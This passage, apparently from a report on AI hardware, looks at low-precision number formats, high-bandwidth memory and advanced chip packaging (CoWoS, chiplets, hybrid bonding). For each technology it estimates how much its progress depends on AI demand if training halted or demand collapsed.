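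How much the Hadamard transform's design matters also depends on model size. On Nvidia's 1.2-billion-parameter model, it made no difference whether the transform worked on 2 or 128 numbers at a time, or whether it included random sign flips. On the 12-billion-parameter model, transforming four numbers at a time was worse than transforming 16, and leaving out the sign flips raised the loss.

Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice during training, after about 8 trillion and 16 trillion tokens. Nvidia traced the first failure to a change unrelated to 4-bit numbers: it had started summing some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to reduce network traffic. The model was also learning to predict tokens further ahead, and these extra predictions counted for so little in the total that BF16 rounded their contribution away. Returning to FP32 fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second failure.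 Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, though earlier 4-bit training could have left the model prone to diverging. Nvidia avoided the failure by returning to an earlier checkpoint and ending the run sooner than planned.

Some evidence also supports testing on small models. Nvidia found that the final layers were sensitive at 1.2 billion parameters and at every larger size it reported. *MixFP4* (2026) reports that the standard NVFP4 recipe was already unstable on a model with 114 million parameters. The recipe Nvidia developed on smaller models carried over to one with 550 billion, with a smaller gap than before. Dory is an exception to the rule about layers, since its developers protected neither the first layers nor the last. Its design keeps the vectors inside the network at a fixed length, which may limit outliers.

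Testing a format properly therefore requires a long training run, but not a frontier-scale budget. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, 2 for each of the three matrix multiplications. The costs below assume a GB300 running at 40% of its BF16 peak and a price of $4 per GPU-hour.

| Run | FLOP | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in *TetraJet-v2* | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | $500 |
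| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | $50,000 |
| Nvidia, 12 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | $800,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |

The run that exposed the late divergence cost about as much as one or two B200s. A full study would cost a few times more because it needs a baseline and several variants. A government laboratory or a well-funded university could pay for such tests during a training halt. The tests would miss failures that appear only after many trillions of tokens, like those of Nemotron 3 Ultra, but nobody would be planning runs that long during a halt.

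### Below four bits

Going from 4 bits to 2, and then to 1, will save proportionally less memory than the earlier halvings. An 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so 2-bit values take up 2.5 bits and 1-bit values 1.5. Going from NVFP4, which takes up 4.5 bits per value, to single bits would therefore cut memory use threefold rather than fourfold. Sharing each scale among more numbers would reduce this overhead but make outliers more damaging.

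Shrinking the numbers further would save even less in the arithmetic. An FP4 multiplier is already tiny because it handles only two significant bits per number, and most of the remaining circuitry adds up the products. The running totals still need many bits because they collect thousands of small products that would otherwise be lost to rounding.

Accuracy also drops sharply. A 2-bit format has only four values, and in Mozaffari's tests, Llama 2 7B lost far more accuracy with 2-bit weights than with 4-bit ones. Models trained with very low-precision weights from the start do much better. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025), a 2-billion-parameter model, uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, but its activations take 8 bits and its training relied on a high-precision copy of the weights.

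Companies that run trained models can use short number formats more freely than those that train them, because they have no gradients to round or small updates to lose. They can adjust the rounding layer by layer on sample texts, and a bad result wastes hours instead of months. They can also store weights in very few bits and expand them just before multiplying, which saves no arithmetic but speeds up text generation when reading the weights from memory is the bottleneck. However, *Scaling Laws for Precision* finds that the more data a model was trained on, the more quality it loses when its weights are rounded to fewer bits after training.

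Some of these savings also apply to training through reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates many answers, which is ordinary inference, and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Thinking Machines Lab gained 20% in speed at this stage, compared with 8% in pretraining. In LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model earned nearly the same rewards with five combinations of shorter formats as with BF16, and it generated answers faster with the shorter formats.

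### Customers for 4-bit circuits

Neural networks are almost the only use for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. Scientists who emulate 64-bit numbers are better off with FP8, because FP4 has so few digits. Demand for short formats also comes from outside datacenters, and makers of laptops and phones would keep wanting them as long as people run models on their own devices. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a model with about 26 billion parameters, with its expert weights in NVFP4 and MXFP8, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 15 gigabytes, compared with 52 in BF16, so it can fit on a good laptop.

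A training halt would remove most of the reason to improve 4-bit training, but developers could still improve inference formats using existing models. If demand collapsed, Nvidia and AMD would have little reason to design 2-bit circuits, but chips with 4-bit circuits would work as well as before. The loss would be modest in either case, because 4 bits can be halved only twice, to 2 and then 1. Even if each halving doubled peak speed, the two together would yield a factor of 4, compared with the factor of 32 that Nvidia has already gained.

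## High-bandwidth memory and its AI buyers

Shorter number formats reduce the number of bytes an AI chip must move, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lets it move them faster. This matters most for generating text, where memory bandwidth often limits speed. HBM is the most expensive part of most AI chips, and AI companies buy nearly all of it.

### Stacked dies and short wires

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of DRAM, the main working memory of phones, PCs and servers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. Manufacturers grind DRAM dies thin and stack 4 to 16 of them. Copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, run vertically through the stack and connect the dies. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. The stack sits within millimetres of the processor, on a layer of wiring fine enough for thousands of connections.

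A memory's bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. Graphics cards mostly use GDDR, whose chips sit around the processor on the circuit board and have 32 data wires each. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, each wire carries 28 billion bits per second (28 Gb/s), so one chip delivers 32 × 28 ÷ 8 = 112 billion bytes per second (112 GB/s).

HBM3E, the type on the B200, has 1,024 data wires per stack. Each wire typically runs at 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s (Siemens, 2026), about a third of the speed of the RTX 5090's wires, but together they deliver about 1,200 GB/s, as much as 11 of the GDDR chips. Matching the B200's total of 8,000 GB/s would take 72 GDDR chips, far more than a circuit board can fit close to one processor. Sending bits over longer wires at higher speed also uses more energy.

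Nvidia's first datacenter GPU with HBM, the P100 of 2016, had a bandwidth of 732 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the fastest GDDR card of the previous generation had 333 GB/s. However, the GDDR card had 32 GB of memory, twice the P100's 16 GB.

### From HBM to HBM4

| Generation | Year | Data wires per stack | Speed per wire (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 |
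| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | about 1,200 |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |

(The years are those of the published standards, except for HBM3E, where 2024 is the year of the first large shipments.)

Nearly all of the bandwidth gain up to HBM3E came from faster wires, while HBM4 doubles the number of wires. JEDEC, which sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025 with a top speed of 8 Gb/s per wire, which HBM3E products already exceeded.

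According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia wanted memory faster than the HBM4 standard's top speed for Rubin, which has eight HBM4 stacks. At that top speed, the stacks would deliver 16.4 trillion bytes per second (TB/s). In July 2026 Nvidia put Rubin's bandwidth at up to 22 TB/s, 2.8 times Blackwell's, but its specification page lists 19.2 TB/s, 2.4 times Blackwell's. Those figures equal 10.7 and 9.4 Gb/s per wire, respectively.

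The lower figure is safer for comparisons. The gap may reflect how hard the fastest memory is to make, since TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) lists an upgrade to HBM4's input and output circuits as a cause of delays in approving suppliers' products.

### Bandwidth per dollar has barely grown

HBM bandwidth per Nvidia datacenter GPU has grown by 26.8% a year since 2016, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold in ten years, compared with 127-fold for peak FP16 speed at its longer-run rate. GDDR bandwidth grew by about 13% a year.

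Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 4.6% a year on GPUs with GDDR and by 7.8% a year across all GPUs with GDDR or HBM. Over ten years, those rates give a gain of 1.6 to 2.1-fold, while FP16 speed per dollar rose 31-fold. GPUs with HBM cost so much more that most of HBM's bandwidth advantage disappears when it is measured per dollar.

These figures divide bandwidth by the GPU's full price, which also covers its arithmetic circuits and Nvidia's profit, so they don't measure the cost of the memory alone. They are still the right figures for a company that mostly generates text for a few users at a time, since it has to buy the whole GPU.

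Rubin partly breaks the pattern of arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth. It has 2.4 times the B200's bandwidth but only 1.6 times its FP16 speed. In FP8, arithmetic speed still grew more than bandwidth, to 3.5 times the B200's.

### More than half the cost of the parts

Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips, not counting networking or the rest of the datacenter.

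| Part | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The estimates are rough. HBM's share could be anywhere from 42 to 62% in early 2024 and from 54 to 73% in late 2025, where the ends of each range set every part's cost at the extreme that most lowers or most raises that share. The ranges overlap, so the rise is likely but not certain. The larger memory of newer chips is good evidence for the rise. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, twice as much as the H200.

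Total spending on parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. These figures and the shares in the table imply that annual HBM spending rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

Rising prices may soon increase memory's share of accelerator costs. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that the average price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, with HBM4 at $3 to $5.50. Rubin has 288 GB, or 2,304 gigabits, so its memory alone would cost $6,900 to $12,700 at those HBM4 prices. An entire B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and memory makes up half of that.

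On that forecast, Rubin's memory would cost between 2.2 and 4 times as much as the B200's and provide 2.4 times the bandwidth. Each dollar spent on memory would then buy somewhere between 10% more and 40% less bandwidth than it did for the B200. AI buyers pay for better memory, but in a shortage their demand also raises the price enough to cancel much of the gain.

Memory forecasts have a poor record, however. In November 2018 the industry's statistics body predicted that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019, but it fell by 32.6%, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*.

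### Who buys HBM

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the remainder in earlier periods was also for AI. Epoch AI could not assign about 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024 to those four companies, but Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, before new US export controls. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December.

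AMD and the Korean memory maker SK hynix developed HBM for graphics, and AMD put it in a gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, in 2015. After the Radeon VII in 2019, AMD went back to GDDR for its gaming cards because it was cheaper and gave gamers enough bandwidth. Gamers are therefore unlikely to replace AI buyers unless HBM becomes much cheaper.

Network equipment makers use HBM to hold packets while a link is busy, as in Broadcom's 2018 Jericho2 router chip. A router chip needs far less HBM than an AI chip, and some routers that use HBM now go into AI datacenters.

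Supercomputers are the best alternative to AI as a market for HBM, since many simulations spend most of their time waiting for memory. Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, has 158,976 processors with 32 GB of HBM each, or about 5.1 million GB. That is enough for only 18,000 Rubin GPUs. A single AI site that NVIDIA is helping to build in Japan will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, and countries build machines like Fugaku only every few years.

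Micron, the third large HBM maker after SK hynix and Samsung, put the whole HBM market at about $4 billion in 2023 and $35 billion in 2025, in statements collected by Silicon Almanac. AI companies were already major customers in 2023, so buyers outside AI probably spent well under that year's $4 billion total, which was itself about a ninth of the 2025 market.

HBM was already improving while its market was small. Bandwidth per stack rose 6.4-fold, or 25% a year, between the first standard in October 2013 and HBM3 in January 2022, then 2.5-fold, or 33% a year, between HBM3 and HBM4. Work on HBM4 also started before the AI boom. Samsung said in April 2025 that it had been helping develop the standard for three years, which puts the start about half a year before ChatGPT came out.

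This is decent evidence that HBM can keep improving without $35 billion a year, though it is weaker than it looks. Nvidia was already selling chips with HBM to AI laboratories from 2016, and it was easier to speed up wires from 1 Gb/s than from 10 Gb/s.

### Nvidia's influence on HBM4E and HBM5

Nvidia strongly influences what memory makers develop. One of its marketing directors, Barry Wagner, chaired the JEDEC subcommittee that wrote the HBM4 standard, and Nvidia then asked for speeds above those in the standard. In 2025 the company planned for 13 TB/s of memory bandwidth in Rubin, which eight stacks could deliver at 6.3 Gb/s per wire. It later raised the target several times, most recently by 10% in January 2026 to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%*. Demand from gamers and scientists would not have given memory makers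 a reason to reach such speeds so soon.

Nvidia also affects stack height. It asked Samsung and SK hynix for more stacks with eight layers instead of twelve, as Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*. Shorter stacks are easier to cool and package. With the same DRAM dies, eight 8-layer stacks would hold 192 GB, compared with 288 GB for eight 12-layer stacks. Bandwidth need not fall, because the shorter stacks have just as many data wires.

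According to a Wccftech headline, SK hynix is sending customers samples of HBM4E, the next version, with 48 GB per stack and 16 Gb/s per wire. That speed gives each stack about 4,100 GB/s, twice the HBM4 standard. Eight such stacks hold 384 GB, the amount TrendForce expected for Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's 2027 chip, in a June note on DRAMeXchange.

Nvidia originally planned a far bigger Rubin Ultra, with four processor dies and 1,000 GB of HBM4E in 16 stacks. The company reportedly cancelled the four-die package because of technical problems, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that by late October Nvidia was reconsidering Rubin Ultra's memory again, while Samsung and SK hynix aimed to ship it eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027. Changes in Nvidia's plans affect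 how much memory the whole industry has to make.

HBM5 is further off, and Samsung is preparing a new DRAM process called 1d for it. The company hopes to start mass production as early as the end of 2027, according to TechNews' *三星加速布局 1D DRAM，目標 2027 年底量產鎖定 HBM5 應用* (2026).

Base dies are becoming more specialized too. More and faster wires need better circuits in the base die, so Samsung now makes it on a 4 nm process meant for processors. These dies took up 50 to 60% of Samsung's 4 nm capacity for outside customers in August 2026, according to *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang, 2026). Memory makers also plan to offer custom base dies from HBM4E onwards. An AI chip designer could move its memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes, from the processor to the base die and use the freed space for arithmetic. A custom base die has only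 one buyer, so its sales depend almost entirely on demand for that buyer's AI chips.

### The 2026 shortage

Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5, the standard memory of PCs and servers, by Micron's estimate in Silicon Almanac. The vertical connections and wide interface take up space, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. TrendForce's figures on DRAMeXchange fit this ratio:

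| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

If the three big makers switched all their HBM wafers to ordinary DRAM at the end of 2026, they could make about 28% more ordinary DRAM (22 ÷ 78).

AI datacenters also buy large amounts of ordinary memory. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 TB of HBM4, but its central processors have up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory that phones use. That is enough for 4,500 phones with 12 GB each.

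Other DRAM buyers now have to pay what AI companies will pay. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports TrendForce's forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, because cloud companies accepted higher prices and other buyers had to follow. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue rose by another 59.5% in the second quarter, while bit shipments grew only modestly. Most of that increase must therefore have come from higher prices.

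Phone makers are among the losers. According to a summary on Ubirata Online, the research firm IDC forecast that sales of chips for mobile devices would fall to $89.8 billion in 2026. The summary attributes the drop to memory taking up more of each phone's cost and manufacturers cutting back elsewhere, rather than to fewer people wanting phones.

The shortage has also strengthened memory makers' position in negotiations over HBM. HBM3E used to sell for four to five times as much per bit as server DDR5, but TrendForce expected that ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. If HBM sells for twice as much per bit but needs three times the wafer area, a wafer of HBM brings in a third less revenue than a wafer of DDR5. Memory makers would then rather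 make DDR5 unless HBM customers pay more, which helps explain the steep forecast for 2027.

According to Epoch AI, large buyers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK hynix and the lithography machines for those lines. If AI demand fell after the lines were finished, they could end up supplying buyers of ordinary DRAM.

### What ordinary DRAM buyers would pay for

Sales of memory for phones, PCs and servers would keep funding smaller memory cells, which let manufacturers fit more bits on each die. SK hynix is moving to its 1c process for server, mobile and graphics memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Samsung uses its own 1c process for HBM4, as Chen (2026) notes in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*. Only 9% of DRAM bits go into HBM, so most of the return on a new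 process comes from other products.

Samsung doesn't depend on Nvidia for its survival. Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of 2026, according to *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026). But AI servers use so much ordinary memory that a collapse in AI demand would also cut DRAM makers' research budgets.

Smaller memory cells mostly add capacity. An HBM stack in 2015 held 1 GB, in four dies of 2 gigabits each. One of Rubin's stacks holds 36 GB, in twelve dies of 24 gigabits each. Denser dies account for a factor of 12 in that 36-fold gain, and taller stacks for a factor of 3. Ordinary buyers would largely have funded the denser dies anyway.

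Bandwidth per stack rose about 19-fold over the same period, based on the specification page's figure for Rubin. Smaller memory cells contributed little to this increase. It came from faster wires, a wider interface and better base dies, which few buyers outside AI need. Some large server memory modules also use dies stacked with through-silicon vias, so the basic technique would survive without AI demand, but those modules don't need a 2,048-wire interface.

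A halt in training alone would barely affect HBM, because generating text is the work that needs it most.

In a collapse, HBM4 would remain available, and HBM4E might still reach the market, since samples exist. After that, the two historical rates give a rough range. If supercomputers and the remaining AI buyers kept HBM going as a small business, bandwidth per stack might again grow by up to 25% a year. If chip designers had to fall back on GDDR, bandwidth per chip would grow by about 13% a year from a much lower starting point. At the lower rate, bandwidth would grow 3.4-fold in ten years, compared with 11-fold at HBM's recent rate. Progress would probably be nearer the lower end, because the cheap ways of speeding up HBM have been used up and its newest base dies need the kind of factory that makes processors.

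## Chip packaging: CoWoS, chiplets and hybrid bonding

Advanced packaging provides the fine wiring between HBM and the processor. It also lets designers build one chip out of several dies, as Nvidia did with the B200 to double the silicon in each GPU. AI companies now take up most of the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method used in nearly all leading AI chips, but other industries paid for much of the early work on packaging.

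### Size limits and defects

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. On standard machines the rectangle measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so no die can be larger than 858 square millimetres, and designers usually stay slightly below that. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls this area a reticle and uses it as a unit of package size. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives 3.3 reticles as about 2,700 square millimetres, or roughly 820 per reticle.

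Large dies also fail more often, because a single defect can ruin a whole die. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, estimate the share of good dies as

(1 + DS ÷ c)^−c,

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre, S is the die's area in square centimetres and c describes how much the defects cluster. The table assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a c of 10.

| Design | Good dies | Silicon used per working chip |
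|---|---|---|
| One die of 800 mm² | 46% | 1,730 mm² |
| Two dies of 400 mm² | 68% | 1,180 mm² |
| Two dies of 440 mm² | 65% | 1,350 mm² |

Two half-size dies use 31% less silicon than one large die. The last row is more realistic because it includes the extra circuits that separate dies need to exchange data. Feng and Ma allow 10% more area for these circuits, which reduces the saving to 22%. The factory also has to test the dies before joining them. If it paired untested dies at random, both would work only 46% of the time, and the saving would disappear.

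The formula underestimates how many GPU dies are usable, because Nvidia can switch off faulty blocks and sell the rest of the die. The H100 ships with 132 of its 144 multiprocessors active. Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70% of B200 dies are usable, with 60% most likely.

Splitting a chip into smaller dies, or chiplets, can reduce its cost. AMD's first EPYC server processor, from 2017, had four dies of 213 square millimetres each. AMD calculated that a single die with the same 32 cores would have measured 777 square millimetres, according to a paper quoted by The Next Platform. The four dies took 10% more silicon than the single die would have, but cost 59% as much. The formula above gives a similar figure, 64%.

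AMD joined its chiplets on an ordinary package base, which is cheaper than packaging with finer wiring. In Feng and Ma's model, packaging a 900-square-millimetre design on a silicon layer costs about as much as the 7 nm chips themselves. They therefore conclude that advanced packaging saves money only with advanced processes, where defects are expensive.

### How CoWoS joins dies and memory

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC first makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors. It attaches the processor dies and HBM stacks to the interposer with tiny solder bumps, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects to the rest of the computer. An interposer can be larger than one reticle because its wires are coarse enough for TSMC to line up several exposures side by side.

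The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as its interposer, with a maximum area of about 2,700 square millimetres. The B200's two dies take up about 1,600 square millimetres and its eight HBM stacks, each 11 by 11 millimetres, take up another 970, which leaves very little room for the gaps between them. Nvidia therefore moved to CoWoS-L, in which most of the interposer is moulded plastic with copper wiring, and small silicon bridges provide fine wiring only where two neighbouring dies need it. TSMC began producing CoWoS-L in 2024 with an interposer size of 3.5 reticles.

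Software treats the B200's two dies as one GPU with one memory. Each die sits beside four of the eight HBM stacks and reads from the other four over the link between the dies. The stacks together deliver 8 trillion bytes per second and the link carries 10 trillion, so the link could carry all the memory traffic. Two separate B200s exchange only 1.8 trillion bytes per second over NVLink. Rubin has the same layout with memory 2.4 times as fast, and would need a link of about 24 trillion bytes per second to keep the same margin.

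### More per chip than per dollar

Joining two dies doubles a GPU's peak FLOP/s, but the buyer pays for both. Nvidia joined two dies that were already close to the maximum size, and each is about as likely to have a defect as an H100's die. Nvidia therefore doesn't get the yield saving that AMD got by replacing one large die with several small ones.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging in 2025, more than the $7.0 billion they spent on processor dies. Part of the packaging money went to attaching HBM, which even a single-die GPU would need.

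Larger packages are unlikely to reduce the packaging cost per processor die much. TSMC (2026) announced that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large processor dies, five times as many as a B200, and 20 HBM stacks. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 16 interposers the size of the B200's, which carry 32 processor dies in total, but only three 14-reticle interposers, which would carry 30. If the price per wafer stayed the same, the packaging cost per die would hardly change.

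Packaging helps the buyer's budget indirectly. Two dies that share a memory wait less for each other than two separate GPUs do, so they achieve more of their peak performance. Higher packaging yields also save money, because a faulty package wastes the dies and memory inside it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, those parts cost about $3,800 in a B200. Raising the yield from 80% to 98% cuts their cost per working package from about $4,700 to under $3,900, a saving of nearly $900, or about 14% of the B200's production cost. TSMC says more than 98% of its 5.5-reticle packages work, as Chang and Chao (2026) report in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*.

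### Xilinx bought CoWoS before Nvidia did

Shang-yi Chiang, who ran research at TSMC, proposed CoWoS in 2009 with Nvidia's graphics chips in mind. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he recalled asking for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment. In his team's simulation, long, wide wires between a GPU and its memory caused losses of about 30% in speed and 60% in power, and a silicon interposer would recover about as much as two new process generations.

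Nvidia praised the idea but did not buy it. By Chiang's account, TSMC wanted a 30% margin when ordinary packaging companies accepted 5%, and customers did not want to risk a product on an untried method. Only Xilinx, which makes reconfigurable chips called FPGAs, bought it. Xilinx ordered 50 wafers a month, and Chiang became "a joke in the company."

Xilinx used CoWoS to join four dies into one FPGA, the Virtex-7 2000T. With 6.8 billion transistors, it was twice the size of competing chips, according to Xilinx (2011). TSMC (2013) listed the markets for these FPGAs as telecom equipment, high-performance computing, medical imaging and the testing of new chip designs. Nvidia's P100 used CoWoS in 2016, followed by supercomputer chips from NEC and Fujitsu and networking chips from Broadcom. By August 2019, TSMC counted more than 60 CoWoS products in production or development.

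Phone makers never adopted CoWoS, because it cost too much. A Qualcomm executive told Chiang that he would pay one cent per square millimetre, but CoWoS cost seven. TSMC then developed InFO, a cheaper method with coarser wiring, which helped it win Apple's business. CoWoS is no closer to the one-cent price today. Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer come to 17 and 24 cents per square millimetre.

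### Who uses CoWoS now

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are below. Amazon's figures and the last row come from subtraction.

| User | Wafers | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 58.5% |
| Google | 81,000 | 13% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 8.6% |
| Amazon | about 47,000 | about 7% |
| Others, or unused | about 84,000 | about 13% |

Epoch AI earlier estimated the four companies' combined share at above 90%, rather than the 87% here. According to Epoch AI, the remaining 13% can include idle capacity and AI chips from companies it doesn't track, such as Microsoft and Meta, as well as demand from outside AI. In the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was scarcest, the four companies used 99% of it. They used only about 10% of the world's most advanced processor wafers that year, because phone and PC makers buy those too.

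If all 84,000 wafers went to buyers outside AI, those buyers would take 7,000 a month. TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025, and analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of a further doubling. Buyers outside AI would use about 7% of the capacity expected at the end of 2026 and 3.5% of the capacity rumoured for 2027.

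Server processors could make that share larger. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* cites an estimate that AMD's orders will rise from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 530,000 in 2027, partly for its EPYC Venice server processors. The estimate doesn't separate these processors from AMD's AI chips, and many of the servers will go into AI datacenters.

CoWoS supply is still short. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive saying so in July, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported the same in September. TSMC is spending 10 to 20% of its $56 billion investment budget for 2026, or $5.6 to $11.2 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and related work, according to *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (赵).

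These expansion plans depend almost entirely on AI orders. TSMC could cut the plans fairly quickly, because packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, and in July TSMC had not yet divided its orders among the equipment makers. A halt in AI training alone would change little, because chips that run existing models need the same packages.

If demand for AI chips collapsed, CoWoS would remain available, probably at lower prices, because factories would have far more capacity than customers needed. Further growth in package size is much less certain. TSMC's largest interposers grew from 2 reticles in 2020 to 3.5 in 2024, or 15% a year, and its plan for 14 reticles in 2028 implies growth of 41% a year. Even the slower growth was partly due to demand from AI customers. Routers, FPGAs and supercomputers could sustain a modest CoWoS business, as they did in the 2010s, but few of them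 need ten large processor dies in one package.

### Chiplets have other buyers

Chiplets depend much less on AI demand. AMD developed them for server processors and soon used them in desktop PCs, and buyers in both markets would still want cheaper processors if AI demand fell. The second EPYC generation, in 2019, also put the processor cores and the input and output circuits on different manufacturing processes, so circuits that gain little from smaller transistors could stay on an older, cheaper process. *CATCH* (Graening et al., 2025) gives analog circuits as another example, since some work better on older processes.

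The savings depend on volume. Each new chiplet design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used in lithography. Feng and Ma estimate that splitting an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm into two chiplets pays off only at about two million units. A company can avoid much of this cost by reusing one chiplet across several products. In their example of three products built from one, two and four copies of the same 7 nm chiplet, the largest product saves nearly three-quarters of its chip design cost. AMD builds its processors in a similar way, so it could keep using chiplets without large AI orders. For a start-up with one accelerator and a small market, a single die might be cheaper.

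### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon without solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, leaving copper pads set in glass. When the two pieces are pressed together, the glass surfaces stick to each other, and heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse. A speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart, so bonding needs rooms nearly as clean as those where chips are made.

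The advantage is density, because halving the spacing between connections quadruples the number that fit in a given area. The spacings below come from TrendForce and SemiWiki.

| Connection | Spacing (micrometres) | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Typical solder microbumps | 30 | 1,100 |
| TSMC's finest stacked dies with microbumps | 16 | 3,900 |
| TSMC's first hybrid bonding | 9 | 12,300 |
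| TSMC's current hybrid bonding | 6 | 27,800 |
| TSMC's goal | 2–3 | 111,000–250,000 |

Phone cameras were the first large market for hybrid bonding. In 2016 Sony began selling image sensors that bonded a wafer of light-sensitive pixels to a wafer of processing circuits. Makers of NAND flash, the storage in phones and PCs, later used the method to join memory cells to their control circuits. AMD brought it to processors in 2022 by stacking extra cache, a small fast memory, on chips for servers and gaming PCs. In 2023 AMD used it in its MI300 accelerators to bond processor dies on top of other dies.

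Makers of camera sensors and flash memory will keep paying for hybrid bonding whatever happens to AI, but only part of their work applies to AI accelerators. They usually bond whole wafers, which is fast but pairs some good dies with bad ones. The losses are tolerable when stacking two layers of small, high-yield dies. In a 16-layer memory stack, however, if 95% of the dies in each layer worked, only 44% of the stacks would have no bad dies. Makers of accelerators and HBM therefore prefer to test dies and place them one by one, which is slower and harder to do precisely. AMD's stacked caches, which gamers and server owners already buy, are the best reason to expect die-by-die bonding to improve without AI demand.

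TSMC expected customers to have completed 30 designs for its densest hybrid bonding by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. In 2029 it plans to stack dies made on its future A14 process, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as its 2 nm version. 赵 reports that TSMC plans to expand capacity in SoIC, its family of die-stacking methods, by more than 90% a year from 2022 to 2027. The share of the new capacity meant for AI is less clear. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, describes the Chiayi plant in Taiwan as the largest SoIC site, aimed at Nvidia's Feynman chips, the generation after Rubin. But equipment makers quoted by 赵 expect the plant to start with a different kind of packaging for Apple and add SoIC and CoWoS later.

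Hybrid bonding in HBM depends much more clearly on demand from AI. Samsung and SK hynix are developing it for taller stacks, because removing the solder bumps leaves room for more layers and helps heat escape. JEDEC made the change less urgent by raising the height limit for HBM4 from 720 to 775 micrometres, which let memory makers keep using bumps. If AI companies stopped buying HBM, memory makers would have little reason to build stacks of 16 or more layers, and the cheaper bumps would be good enough for the rest of the market.

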